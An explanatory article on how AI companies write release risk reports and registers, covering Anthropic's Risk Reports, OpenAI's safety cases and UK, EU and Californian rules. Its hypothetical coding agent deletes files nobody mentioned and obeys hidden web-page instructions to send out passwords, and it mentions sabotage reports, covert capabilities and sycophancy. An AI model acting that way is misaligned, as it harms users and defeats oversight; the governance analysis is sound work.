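# Risk reports and the decision to release an AI model

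## What is a release risk report?

A release risk report is a document that an AI company prepares before it releases a model. It lists the harms the model could cause, the safeguards against each one, the risk that remains, who is responsible for that risk, and the conditions for release. An authorized person or body then decides whether to release the model, release it with conditions, or withhold it. The idea comes from older safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power. AI companies have adopted parts of it since 2023, mainly for their most capable ("frontier") models and for catastrophic harms, such as help with biological weapons and large-scale cyberattacks.

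OpenAI held back its model GPT-6.1 Astra to gain time to meet its own safety standards, according to its post of 18 November 2026, *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026). The company takes a model through three stages: research in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments), practical use by its own employees, and release to outsiders. The model must pass a safety review before each move, and OpenAI weighs the combined safeguards against what the model can do and what it can access. On 30 November, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development.

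In a hypothetical release decision, a company has finished a coding agent, a model that writes and runs software on a user's behalf. Testers have found three problems. The agent can help an unskilled person write malware that steals bank logins, it sometimes deletes files the user never mentioned, and it obeys instructions that strangers hide in web pages. A filter now blocks most requests for malware, and the agent asks for confirmation before it deletes anything. Nobody has a working fix for the hidden instructions. Someone at the company must decide whether to launch the agent on Monday as planned.

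### The terms of the decision

*Severity* means how bad a harm would be if it happened, regardless of how likely it is. One user may lose an afternoon to a deleted folder, while thousands of people could lose their savings to a wave of stolen bank logins. The UK's National Risk Register classes an event as catastrophic, its highest level, if it causes tens of billions of pounds of economic damage or kills more than 1,000 people. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, includes this benchmark in its report *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*.

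*Likelihood* is the chance of the harm over a stated period or amount of use. The report has to state the period or amount because a 1% chance per year is a very different risk from a 1% chance per conversation. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the US Federal Aviation Administration, which limits catastrophic aircraft failures to less than one per billion flight hours. For a single plane, that is one failure in about 114,000 years of continuous flight.

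*Inherent risk* combines severity and likelihood before anyone counts a safeguard. Suppose analysts put at 2% a year the chance that criminals use the coding agent for a theft campaign that costs its victims $500 million. Multiplying the two gives an expected loss:

0.02 × $500 million = $10 million a year

A *mitigation* is a safeguard, such as the malware filter, that makes a harm less likely or less severe. *Residual risk* is the risk that remains with the safeguards actually in place. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) calls this "leftover risk". If the filter cuts the chance of the theft campaign by 90%, the residual risk is 0.002 × $500 million, or $1 million a year.

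That last figure assumes that the filter runs everywhere. If it covers only three quarters of the traffic, and criminals are as common in the uncovered quarter as elsewhere, the sum changes:

(0.25 × 0.02 + 0.75 × 0.002) × $500 million = $3.25 million a year

So a gap in a quarter of the traffic more than triples the residual risk. Such gaps occur. Anthropic runs classifiers, automatic filters that stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Citing Anthropic's own disclosure, The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 the classifiers did not run on any traffic through the company's human feedback platforms, where roughly 50,000 people generated around 133 million exchanges. Any estimate of residual risk from that period that assumed full coverage relied on a safeguard that was partly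 absent. How much this raised the actual risk depends on who those people were and what they asked.

Multiplying probability by severity can also hide differences between risks. A 2% chance of losing $500 million and a certain loss of $10 million give the same product, though most companies would treat them very differently. This is a good reason to record severity separately as well as the combined figure.

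The *risk owner* is the named person responsible for managing one risk, which includes reducing it and knowing its current state. In the invented case, the head of the agent security team might own the risk from the hidden instructions. The *approver* is the named person or body that judges whether the residual risk is tolerable and has the authority to accept it and allow release. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer normally have the final say.

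A *release condition* is a checkable requirement that must hold before release, or continue to hold after it. One example is "The filter runs on all customer traffic, and the agent stays offline whenever it does not." A promise to "keep an eye on malware" would not qualify, because nobody could show that the company had broken it. Campos and colleagues give a fictional example in which, if a model solves 60% of Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, the developer must maintain a specified level of security to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1%.

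The approver of the coding agent can use these terms to decide how to handle each risk. She might accept the small risk of deleted files, accept the malware risk only if the filter covers everything, and avoid the third risk by shipping the agent without web browsing. If the product is useless without browsing, she can block the release.

### Five documents that readers confuse

Several documents are relevant to a release decision, and companies use their names loosely. The table distinguishes them by purpose, readers and timing.

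| Document | Purpose | Main readers | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | To set the company's policy on how it assesses severe risks and decides what to do about them | The public, regulators, staff | Before any particular model; the company revises it from time to time |
| Risk register | To keep track of every identified risk, with one entry for each | Risk owners and other staff | Continuously |
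| Risk report | To assess the risks, the safeguards and the residual risk, and reach an overall conclusion | Approvers, the board, outside reviewers; often the public | Before a decision, or at regular intervals |
| System card | To describe a model's tests, abilities and safeguards | Users, researchers, the public | With the model's release |
| Safety case | To argue from evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use | Approvers, reviewers, regulators | Before that use begins, with updates when the system or its use changes |

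A safety framework is general, and how much it constrains a company depends on whether it says when to halt development or deployment. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared the policies of twelve companies. Nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development. Under a policy with neither, staff may measure a risk carefully and still have no rule that requires the company to withhold the model if the result is bad.

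The risk register is a working list of risks. Campos and colleagues recommend that developers keep it up to date at all times and open to all employees, and that it record each risk's owner, its level before and after mitigation, and the state of its safeguards. But the list doesn't assess the model as a whole. Three risks may each look acceptable because the same filter protects against all of them, in which case one way around the filter would defeat the protection against all three. Someone has to consider the entries together, and a risk report is the natural place to do it.

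Anthropic's Risk Reports are the most developed public example, but they differ from a release risk report in their timing. Under its current policy, the company publishes one every three to six months rather than with each new model, so a model can be released between reports. Each report covers every model that was publicly available on a date no more than 30 days before publication, along with some models that only staff use. To narrow the gap between reports, Anthropic also commits to publishing a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already publicly analysed. The executives who approve a report also decide on any deployment plans that follow from it, so the reports do inform decisions, although much of each one necessarily concerns models that people are already using.

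Anthropic acknowledges that its Risk Reports and system cards share much of their material. A Risk Report adds an analysis of the residual risk from each type of threat, an overall assessment, and an explanation of whether the benefits justify the risks. For example, a system card might show that a model refused 98% of dangerous requests in a test, and the Risk Report would address whether that was enough to release it.

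A safety case comes closest to proof. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, describes safety cases as comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk. The company wants structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward). It called the full safety case an "aspirational north star" because, it said, each new level of capability brings complexity that aviation and nuclear engineers do not face. By November OpenAI was listing safety cases among the processes it had introduced, though these may not have reached the rigour it had hoped for in September.

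In practice, the types overlap. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026 edition) structures its chapter on misalignment (AI systems acting against their developers' intentions) much like a safety case. The chapter is built around eight numbered claims, the first of which is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.

### Where the practice comes from

Safety engineers keep a hazard log, a running list of the ways a system could cause harm, with the cause and the control for each. Before the system goes into service, an authorized person formally accepts the risk that remains after the controls, based on the facts in the log. A risk register informs a go/no-go decision in the same way.

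AI developers drew on nuclear energy, finance and national security when they wrote their frameworks, as the Frontier Model Forum explains, but some of the older methods don't work well for AI. Nuclear engineers can often base their estimates on how often components have failed. AI developers have little such history, so they mostly describe risk in words, and the numbers they do give often come from asking experts. They also worry more about people who try to defeat the safeguards, whereas risk management in aviation concentrates on unintended failures.

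Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework late that year. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies. These early documents focused on thresholds, the dangerous levels of capability at which a model must have stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) restated the original promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk below acceptable levels.

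Risk reports came later. In October 2025 Anthropic (2025) completed a pilot risk report on sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. It judged this risk to be "very low, but not completely negligible" for its model Claude Opus 4. No release depended on this finding, because Anthropic had already concluded that the model was below the capability threshold at which its policy would call for such a report. The pilot also showed how quickly an assessment ages. It used evidence up to 20 August, and by the time Anthropic finalised the text on 26 October, the company had two newer models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, that the conclusions did not cover.

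A second sabotage report, for Claude Opus 4.6, followed in February 2026. METR (2026) reviewed it and agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found several of the supporting claims weak. METR said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. An approver cannot have this evidence on the day of release, so a conclusion that relies on it gives weaker support to a release decision than to a later review.

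Later that month Anthropic rewrote its policy and made Risk Reports a regular requirement. The new policy separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own, because the least careful developers would set the pace if the careful ones stopped. Anthropic therefore relies partly on the published reasoning in its Risk Reports where it once relied on a fixed rule, and outsiders have criticized that reasoning. In May 2026 METR (2026) judged that the February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion that the catastrophic risk from automated research and development was very low. In August Anthropic raised its estimate of a different risk, catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings, from very low to low, as The Next Web reported.

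### No common format

As of late November 2026, AI companies do not appear to share a common format for a go/no-go risk report. METR found common elements in the twelve frameworks but described each policy as unique. Kumari reported in November that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were still using their own evaluation frameworks, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. That same month, the United Nations was urging countries to work towards a common framework for managing AI risks, according to Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules*.

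Regulation may make the documents more alike. METR notes that California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, and that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories to define measurable tiers of risk. The Californian law also provides for transparency reports, and the European code for a report on each model. But a filing for a regulator and an internal record of a decision have different readers, and a company could standardise one without the other.

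For now, established risk management is the best standard for judging what AI companies publish. Campos and colleagues compared company practices with that standard in 2025 and pointed to three gaps. Companies did not search for risks systematically, did not quantify them, even roughly, and had no well-defined risk tolerance, which is a level of risk that a company commits not to exceed. The lack of a risk tolerance matters most for a release decision. An approver who knows the residual risk can still decide without a stated limit, but nobody else can check the decision.

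## Why keep the explanation of a risk apart from the decision to launch?

An explanation of a risk sets out what a company knows and doesn't know about it. A decision to launch states which residual risk the company accepts, who accepts it, for which release and on what conditions. Either can be wrong when the other is sound. Testers may measure a danger accurately and an executive may still accept too much of it, or an executive may apply a sensible limit to a measurement that is wrong by a factor of ten. Two people can also agree on every fact about a model and disagree about launching it because one tolerates more risk.

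A thorough explanation can easily pass for a decision. Suppose the company with the coding agent prints this paragraph in its system card:

> Our testers hid instructions in 400 web pages and asked the agent to work with those pages. The agent obeyed the hidden instructions on 44 pages, or 11%, compared with 34% for our previous model. All the pages were in English, and we do not yet know how the agent behaves in other languages. We expect attackers to find better methods over time. We have trained the agent to treat text from the web with suspicion, and we continue to invest in this area. We believe our safeguards are appropriate to the agent's abilities.

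The paragraph candidly gives the failure rate, the size of the test, a comparison and two things the company doesn't know. But readers can't tell whether the company considers 11% acceptable, or whether it would have launched at 20%. The last sentence sounds like a decision, but it doesn't give a limit, an approver or a product version, and the company could reuse it unchanged if the failure rate doubled.

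The decision itself would fit in a few lines:

> I accept the residual risk from hidden instructions for version 1.0 of the agent, for business customers only, with browsing limited to sites the customer has approved. I rely on the assessment of 3 March, which puts the attack success rate at 11%. My acceptance ends on 3 June, or as soon as a test shows a rate above 15%. Signed, the chief product officer.

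These lines contain almost no information about the risk. Someone who had only the decision could not tell whether 11% was a careful measurement or a guess. A company therefore needs both the explanation and the decision, and the dispute is about whether the same people should write them in the same document.

### The case for separation

The main argument for separating the explanation from the decision is that people who must justify a launch have an incentive to understate its risks. Assessing a risk involves dozens of small judgments. People testing an AI agent, for example, decide how many days to spend on attacks, whether a partial success counts, and whether to describe the result as "a low rate" or "one page in nine". If they must also make the case for launching, they may favor the choices that make the risk look smaller, and the findings can end up understated without anyone lying.

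Keeping the explanation of a risk apart from the decision to launch matters more as the evidence becomes harder to interpret. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming more difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". An assessor who favours the launch can do little to change the result of a test with a clear pass mark, but she has far more influence when the result depends on her judgment.

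British MPs heard about such pressures in the inquiry behind *Guardrails for growth*, which the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published on 18 November 2026. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, former employees described commercial pressures, contractual restrictions and financial disincentives that can discourage staff from raising concerns. The committee also heard that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them. This testimony about assessors' working conditions makes softened findings plausible, but it doesn't measure how often they occur.

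The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, said that it would not designate any system as "safe" or take responsibility for release decisions, as the law firm Gilbert + Tobin reported in *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*. An institute that had declared a model safe would have a reputation to protect when later tests found a problem, so it would find it harder to correct itself than one that had only published findings.

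Publication gives companies a more practical reason to separate the documents. If testers find a phrase that gets past the malware filter, the approver should see it, but it should be kept from the public until someone has fixed the filter. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists legal duties, trade secrets, public safety and personal privacy among the grounds for redacting a Risk Report. Each report therefore has several versions. At least 200 employees receive the full text, all staff with regular clearance receive a version with minimal redactions, and the public receives a third version, in which Anthropic must disclose that each redaction exists. Until July 2026, the policy entitled everyone with regular clearance to the full text. Anthropic restricted access because some information might be both important to the assessment and too sensitive to share so widely.

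An approver who read only the redacted public report could miss some of the most important evidence. Anthropic's policy allows for this problem by defining a report as "significantly redacted" if an outside reader could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with its conclusions. An internal decision record needs no redactions, because its readers are allowed to see all the evidence. Even a published record would give attackers little help if it contained only names, dates and limits.

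Separate documents also preserve the history of a decision. Staff should update the assessment whenever they learn something new, but they should leave the record of the decision as it was on the day. If testers later find that the true rate was 18% all along, they should correct the assessment, and the company should still be able to see that the approver relied on 11%. If staff keep revising a single document, it becomes hard to establish who knew what.

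### The case against it

A risk assessment doesn't constrain anyone if no decision depends on it. Being candid is also easy in that case, because admitting a risk has no consequences. The testers could report their 11%, and the company could publish it and still launch the agent on Monday, just as it would have at 2% or 40%.

The AI Security Institute has this problem at national scale. Its distance from the decision to launch keeps its findings credible but also leaves them non-binding. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that the institute relies on voluntary cooperation, which does not guarantee action when the public assessment of a model differs from the company's own. If the institute found a serious danger and the company disagreed, the launch would go ahead unless the company changed its mind.

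Separation can make the assessment less useful, because testers who don't know what the approver is considering may test the wrong product. They might spend a month on an agent with unrestricted browsing when the company plans to allow only approved sites. Separation can also make it unclear who is responsible. After an accident, the approver may say she relied on the experts, and the experts may reply that they never recommended launching.

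Anthropic's policy has a mild form of the same weakness. When a Risk Report describes a safeguard, Anthropic promises either to keep its practice in line with the description or to track and report noteworthy changes, generally in a later Risk Report. It also says it should try hard to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase the risk. The company may therefore change a filter that a published conclusion depends on and explain the change months later. That is a reasonable standard of honesty for an explanation, but a release condition would have to be stricter, because its purpose is to stop the release or reopen the decision when the filter changes.

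### Two linked documents

A company can largely answer both objections by having different people write two separate documents. The assessors write and sign the assessment. The approver writes the decision, cites the exact version of the assessment she relied on, and explains any disagreement with it. The company also requires a signed decision before launch, so that nobody can release the model based on the assessment alone.

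Suppose two weeks after the agent's launch, testers try a new kind of attack and it succeeds 18% of the time. They issue a new version of the assessment. The approver's limit was 15%, so her acceptance ends, and the company must restrict the agent or ask her for a new decision. If the company had only the system card, the new figure would lead to action only if someone noticed it and chose to raise it.

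Separating the explanation from the decision removes some of the pressure on assessors to soften their findings, because they no longer have to argue for the launch. But they still work for the company, they know the planned date, and the approver may control their budget. The approver can also cite a long assessment that she has barely read, which is a good reason to make her write down the figure she relied on.

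A more serious limit applies to models that the company cannot take back. According to the Society for Computers & Law, the committee heard that some models cannot reliably be recalled once people have copied them widely. This is normally true of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. An approver can write that her acceptance ends at 15%, but that would not affect the copies already in circulation. Conditions that apply only after launch do little to limit the risk from these models, so the company has to rely almost entirely on the assessment it makes beforehand.

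Anthropic's internal procedure already has much of this structure. In October 2024 the company introduced separate Capability Reports and Safeguards Reports to give decision makers a more complete picture of a model's risk. Under the current rules, subject-matter experts draft the Risk Report and colleagues look for gaps and weak methods. Usefully, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive this criticism along with the draft.

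After approving the report, the executives send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, along with their decisions and the internal feedback. The policy thus treats the report and the decisions as separate. Of these documents, it requires Anthropic to publish only the report, so outsiders can read the explanation without the decisions or the objections that accompanied it. Inside the company, the separation is incomplete because the executives who decide whether the assessment is adequate also decide on the plans that depend on it.

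### Anthropic's Risk Reports as a basis for release

The latest version of the policy appears to be 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026. It requires a Risk Report to give estimates of residual risk and an overall assessment, and to explain how the company chose which threats to examine, what its tests found for each model, and how well the safeguards worked. The policy uses the term "risk-benefit determination" for weighing benefits against risks.

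Anthropic also commits to saying when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the total risk because of rival models. If the company finds that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and justifies going ahead partly because others would impose that risk anyway, it must describe how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors, how the comparison affected its assessment, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. These requirements make it harder to justify a launch with a weak argument that appeals only generally to competition.

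The risk-benefit determination comes close to a launch decision, because it supplies the judgment missing from the invented system card, that the company has weighed a known risk and considers it worth taking. But a launch decision concerns a particular release on a particular day, while a Risk Report concerns all the models within its scope on its coverage date, the day on which the company takes stock. In Anthropic's August 2026 report, the misalignment chapter mainly covers two models, Mythos 5 and one it calls Model 2, and discusses the others in a short section near the end.

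A Risk Report can appear long after the release of a model it covers. If one report has a coverage date of 1 January and appears on 31 January, the next may appear as late as 31 July, so a model released on 2 January might go almost seven months without a Risk Report that covers it. Anthropic deliberately accepted some of this delay when the July revision introduced the coverage date, which lets staff write a thorough report without adding very recent changes at short notice. That is sensible for a document that should remain useful for months, but the person approving a launch most needs to know about those recent changes.

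Anthropic fills part of the gap by publishing separate analyses for significantly more capable models. But the criterion is capability, so a model of similar ability with weaker safeguards or a much larger audience would not meet it, even though either change could raise the residual risk. According to the Society for Computers & Law, the UK committee wants reassessment after material changes in a system's safeguards or use, as well as its capabilities.

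Anthropic follows a different timetable for models that only its staff use. If it determines that such a model could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those it has already analysed in public, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. In the next Risk Report, it must also discuss how it decided to put models into internal use between reports and whether those decisions still appear reasonable. This review is useful because an executive who knows she will have to defend a decision in public six months later has a reason to take care over it, but the model will have been running in the meantime.

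System cards accompany model releases, but the policy ties the risk-benefit determination to the Risk Report. On launch day, a reader may therefore have a current description of the new model and an older judgment about whether its predecessors were worth the risk.

A Risk Report can provide the reasoning for a go/no-go decision if it covers the model and comes out shortly before launch. For a model launched between reports, Risk Reports can provide background beforehand and a check afterward. Someone still has to make the decision at launch, and the policy makes the Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for approving relevant deployment decisions based on the company's risk assessments. If Anthropic records these approvals for each release, they are its closest equivalent to the short decision record described above.

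In a post of 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that the law should require risk assessments earlier, before companies start training a new frontier model or put it into internal use. The assessments would cover risks from alignment, monitoring and security. Regulators could block training, internal use or commercial release if they found the risk unacceptable, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work*. This would tie the decision to the assessment much more closely than Anthropic's own policy does.

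### Publication, acceptance and the power to stop

California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, mainly requires developers to explain risks. A large frontier developer must publish a report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. The developer may remove trade secrets and material that would endanger security or public safety, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

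The statute does not set a level of risk at which a company must withhold a model, or give the state power to block a release. But a large developer's safety framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy, and the company must comply with the framework it has published. The state can therefore enforce a launch rule written into the framework, but only to the extent that the rule is firm. This gives a cautious legal department a reason to keep the firmest promises out of the framework.

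Anthropic uses separate documents for its legal duties where they differ from its Responsible Scaling Policy. In a list that thezvi discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, calls its "frontier compliance framework" a weaker alternative with no binding provisions on internal deployment. A statute and a voluntary policy can define catastrophic risk differently, so having two documents doesn't prove that Anthropic intends to avoid obligations. But a reader who wants to know what the company must do, rather than what it says it will do, has to consult the compliance framework.

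The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice asks for a decision as well as an explanation. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories whose models pose systemic risks (broadly, large-scale harms from the most capable models) must define in advance what would make those risks acceptable. They must then determine whether the risks meet these criteria, with a margin for error, and go ahead only if they do. Otherwise, they must take steps such as adding safeguards, restricting the model or keeping it off the market.

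The signatory also sends the EU's AI Office a report, normally by the time the model goes on the market. The report must justify the company's conclusion that the risks are acceptable, describe the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and explain how the company decided to proceed. Those are most of the elements of a go/no-go record, though the public may see only a summary. The company still writes its own acceptance criteria, so a lenient company can follow the procedure and approve a model that a stricter one would hold back. However, the AI Act allows the European Commission to require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

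The UK has no law of either kind for frontier AI. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found ten gaps in the country's arrangements, including the absence of safety evidence before release and of any power to restrict or halt deployment. It recommended requiring developers of designated high-risk systems to substantiate their safety claims and give independent evaluators meaningful access. A new regulator could require independent verification of those claims, pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend a service whose risks nobody can control.

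The committee's plan would separate explanation from decision within the state. The AI Security Institute would supply technical evidence, ministers answerable to Parliament would decide how much risk society should accept, and the regulator would enforce the limits. The regulator would be separate from the institute, so the people who test a model would not also have to defend the choice to allow or forbid it. The plan also answers the complaint that a separate assessment binds nobody, because the regulator could act on the evidence even when the company disagreed with it. The plan's success would depend largely on whether ministers could write limits precise enough for the regulator to apply to a particular model in the weeks before a launch.

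The government has not yet gone that far. At the end of November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for international agreement on four guardrails, none of which includes a power to block a release. The guardrails, set out in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, include openness from developers about what they know and independent expert checks on how they manage the risks. Burnham also asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with evaluation.

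## What should each entry in the risk register record?

A register entry should show the approver what could go wrong, how likely that is with today's safeguards, who is managing the risk and what the company has decided about it. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), most AI-specific risk management standards predate frontier models and address narrower systems. Companies can instead borrow the entry's fields from military engineering, aviation and cybersecurity.

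Ten fields are enough for a launch decision: the harm scenario, severity, inherent risk, mitigations, residual risk, risk owner, disposition, approver, release condition and review date. The example here is version 2.0 of the invented coding agent, which browses the open web and runs commands on the user's computer. The company wants to offer it first to 5,000 businesses whose identity has been checked, and expects them to run about a million browsing tasks a month.

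### The fields that describe the risk

The harm scenario is a short account of how the harm would happen. *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025), guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives "I'm worried about floods" as an example of a risk stated too vaguely to analyse. In the improved version, a hurricane causes a storm surge that floods the data centre, damages critical file servers and costs the business revenue. A complete scenario names the source of the trouble, the conditions that allow it, what it affects and the result.

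"Prompt injection", the usual name for an attack through hidden instructions, is too vague for a risk register entry. A usable scenario would be: "While fixing a bug, the agent reads a web page with hidden text that tells it to send the user's saved passwords to an outside address. The agent obeys, and a stranger logs in to the user's cloud account." Testers can build that page, plant a fake password and count how often the agent sends it to the outside address. If the entry gave only the label, they might check whether a web page can make the agent insult its user, fix that, and close the entry without testing for password theft.

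Each entry needs to record severity as well as likelihood, because a register that recorded only likelihood would rank a minor fault that happens every week above a pandemic. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a standard for military equipment, has four categories of severity. The lowest covers losses under $100,000, and the highest, "catastrophic", starts at one death or a loss of $10 million. This scale is too coarse at the top for AI because it puts one fatal mistake in the same category as a biological attack, so it is safer to describe the worst credible outcome in words.

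A safeguard can lower severity only if it makes the harm itself smaller. If the agent uses passwords that expire after ten minutes, a thief can do less with a stolen one, so a lower severity is fair. A filter that stops nine attacks in ten should lower the likelihood instead, because it makes the harm rarer but the victim of the tenth attack still loses as much as before.

Anyone who lowers the severity as well counts the filter twice. In the earlier example of a $500 million theft, the filter left a 0.2% chance a year, or a residual risk of $1 million. Suppose an analyst also reduces the severity to $50 million because the theft now seems a smaller worry:

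0.002 × $50 million = $100,000 a year

The register now understates the risk by a factor of ten, although nothing about the product has changed.

Severity ratings also determine how much scrutiny a risk receives. In the Department of Defense's matrix, a catastrophic harm of "remote" probability is a Serious risk, and a representative of the users must formally agree before anyone accepts it. If an analyst rates the harm one category lower, as "critical", the risk becomes Medium and the standard no longer requires that agreement. A catastrophic harm never rates Low, however rare, and it leaves the matrix only if designers eliminate the hazard, which warnings and training don't do.

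US air traffic control has a similar rule. The FAA's *ATO SMS Manual* (2026) requires management's agreement when staff rely on procedures and training alone to reduce a risk of catastrophic or hazardous severity. A team could avoid that check by rating the severity lower.

Each entry should record the inherent risk, which is the risk before safeguards, so that the approver can see how much depends on the safeguards. Two risks might each cause 2 to 10 leaks a month with safeguards in place, but if the safeguards failed, one might cause 20 to 100 and the other 2,000 to 10,000. Inherent risk can be hard to define because few systems have no protection at all, so NIST usually works with "current risk", which takes into account the steps an organisation has already taken. An AI company has the same difficulty with a model trained to refuse dangerous requests, so the entry should state which safeguards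 its estimate of inherent risk leaves out.

Each mitigation needs its own line, with its status and the evidence for that status. The Department of Defense requires teams to confirm both that a safeguard is in place and that it works. The *Sample Risk Register*, a generic template for AI products, gives only one status for each risk. One entry concerns an untested procedure for returning to an earlier version of the software. The mitigation is to run a drill before launch, and the status is "Open", so a reader can't tell whether anyone has scheduled or run the drill, or whether it failed.

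A register that mixes planned safeguards with working ones makes the product look safer than it is. NIST asks analysts to count planned controls as well as existing ones when they estimate likelihood and impact. That is reasonable for planning a budget, but a filter due in October won't protect anyone who uses the agent in September. The military standard avoids this problem with a separate "target risk", the level the manager plans to reach.

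Safeguards can also create risks that need their own entries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases, gives the example of training a model on human feedback. This can reduce harmful answers but also make the model more sycophantic, so that it flatters users or agrees with them too readily.

Residual risk should appear as a range. For the leaked passwords, the estimate is 2 to 10 leaks a month, which the assessors worked out from test results and expected use. If they reported only the midpoint of 6, an approver who could tolerate 8 might sign without realising that the true figure could exceed 8. The entry should also explain why the range is wide. More testing will narrow it if the assessors have tried too few web pages, but much less so if they don't know how many attackers will target the agent.

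### The fields that record the decision

The risk owner manages the risk between decisions. When nobody has that job, a filter's failure rate can climb for weeks while the security team assumes the product team is watching it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* also lets the owner, or "duty holder", choose between accepting a residual risk and spending more to reduce it. For a launch, it is better for a separate approver to make that choice, because an owner who is short of staff could otherwise accept the risk instead of reducing it. NIST describes a similar division in US federal agencies, where a system's owner may be responsible for a risk while a separate authorizing official is accountable for it.

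The disposition is the decision about the risk that remains: accept, accept with conditions, avoid by removing the feature, or block release. NIST's list of responses to cybersecurity risk is slightly different: accept, transfer, mitigate and avoid. "Mitigate" describes work to be done, so it doesn't settle whether the company can launch with the risk that's left. "Transfer" usually means insurance, which might repay the company but wouldn't restore a customer's deleted database. NIST notes that a company can't transfer some losses, such as the loss of customers' trust. If an entry records a residual risk but no disposition, and a launch date is already set, the product may go out simply because nobody stopped it.

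Each entry should name the person who accepted the risk, to show that someone with enough authority made the decision. The Department of Defense requires a risk to be accepted before people, equipment or the environment are exposed to the hazard. Its hazard record gives the approver's title and organisation, the date, and the location of the signed document. If an entry contains only "risk accepted", an engineer may have written it just to close the item, and nobody could find out later whether the chief executive knew about the risk.

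Each entry should record any release condition, because the condition limits what the approver has agreed to. For the leaked passwords, she accepts the risk on condition that the company withdraws browsing if leaks exceed 10 in any month. Without this limit, her approval of 2 to 10 leaks would still appear to cover 50. The *Sample Risk Register* advises making approval conditional while high-impact risks remain open, but its entries have no field for the condition, so each team would have to decide what it had promised.

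The review date makes someone look at the entry again even if nothing seems to have gone wrong. Without a date, an acceptance meant for a three-month trial can still be in force two years later. A release condition catches only the changes someone thought to measure, so it may miss a new method of attack or customers starting to use the agent for payroll. NIST suggests recording the dates of the last and next assessments in a more detailed file linked to the register, and advises organisations to keep measuring risks they have accepted.

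### The register in the 2025 framework

Campos and colleagues suggest recording six items for each risk: the owner, the risk levels, the key risk indicators, the state of the safeguards with their key control indicators, a mapping between the two kinds of indicator, and an action plan with deadlines, responsibilities and resources. A key risk indicator, such as the model's score on a set of hacking tasks, measures how dangerous the model is. A key control indicator, such as the share of attacks that a filter stops, measures how well the safeguards work.

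The mapping is the best part of the proposal and is worth copying in a launch register. For each level of danger, it gives the required strength of the safeguards and the expected residual risk. For the coding agent, it might require the filter to stop 90% of hidden instructions once the agent can work unattended for an hour. A company that writes this down before testing can't easily decide afterwards that 80% is enough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) asks companies to show, with risk modelling, why the safeguards required at each level keep the residual risk tolerable.

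A launch decision needs a disposition, an approver, a release condition and a review date, none of which this register lists. It also needs the harm scenario and a separate severity rating, which the framework covers in its risk modelling. The action plan can't replace the release condition, because an approver who reads "test the deletion safeguard by 15 September" still doesn't know whether the launch must wait for the result.

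The two kinds of register have different purposes. Campos and colleagues designed theirs to inform staff, and they ask separately for senior managers to have clear go/no-go protocols. Their register records the risk level of the company's riskiest model, which is sensible for monitoring a whole company, but someone approving a release needs the risk level of the version being released. The military standard meets this need by tying each hazard and its safeguards to specific versions.

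Ten fields for every risk may seem like a lot of paperwork, and busy teams could fill them with stock phrases. There are two sensible ways to keep the register short without dropping the fields that record a decision. NIST recommends keeping the register as a summary and putting assumptions and detailed results in the linked file. It also allows organisations to set a minimum level of risk for inclusion, provided they apply it consistently.

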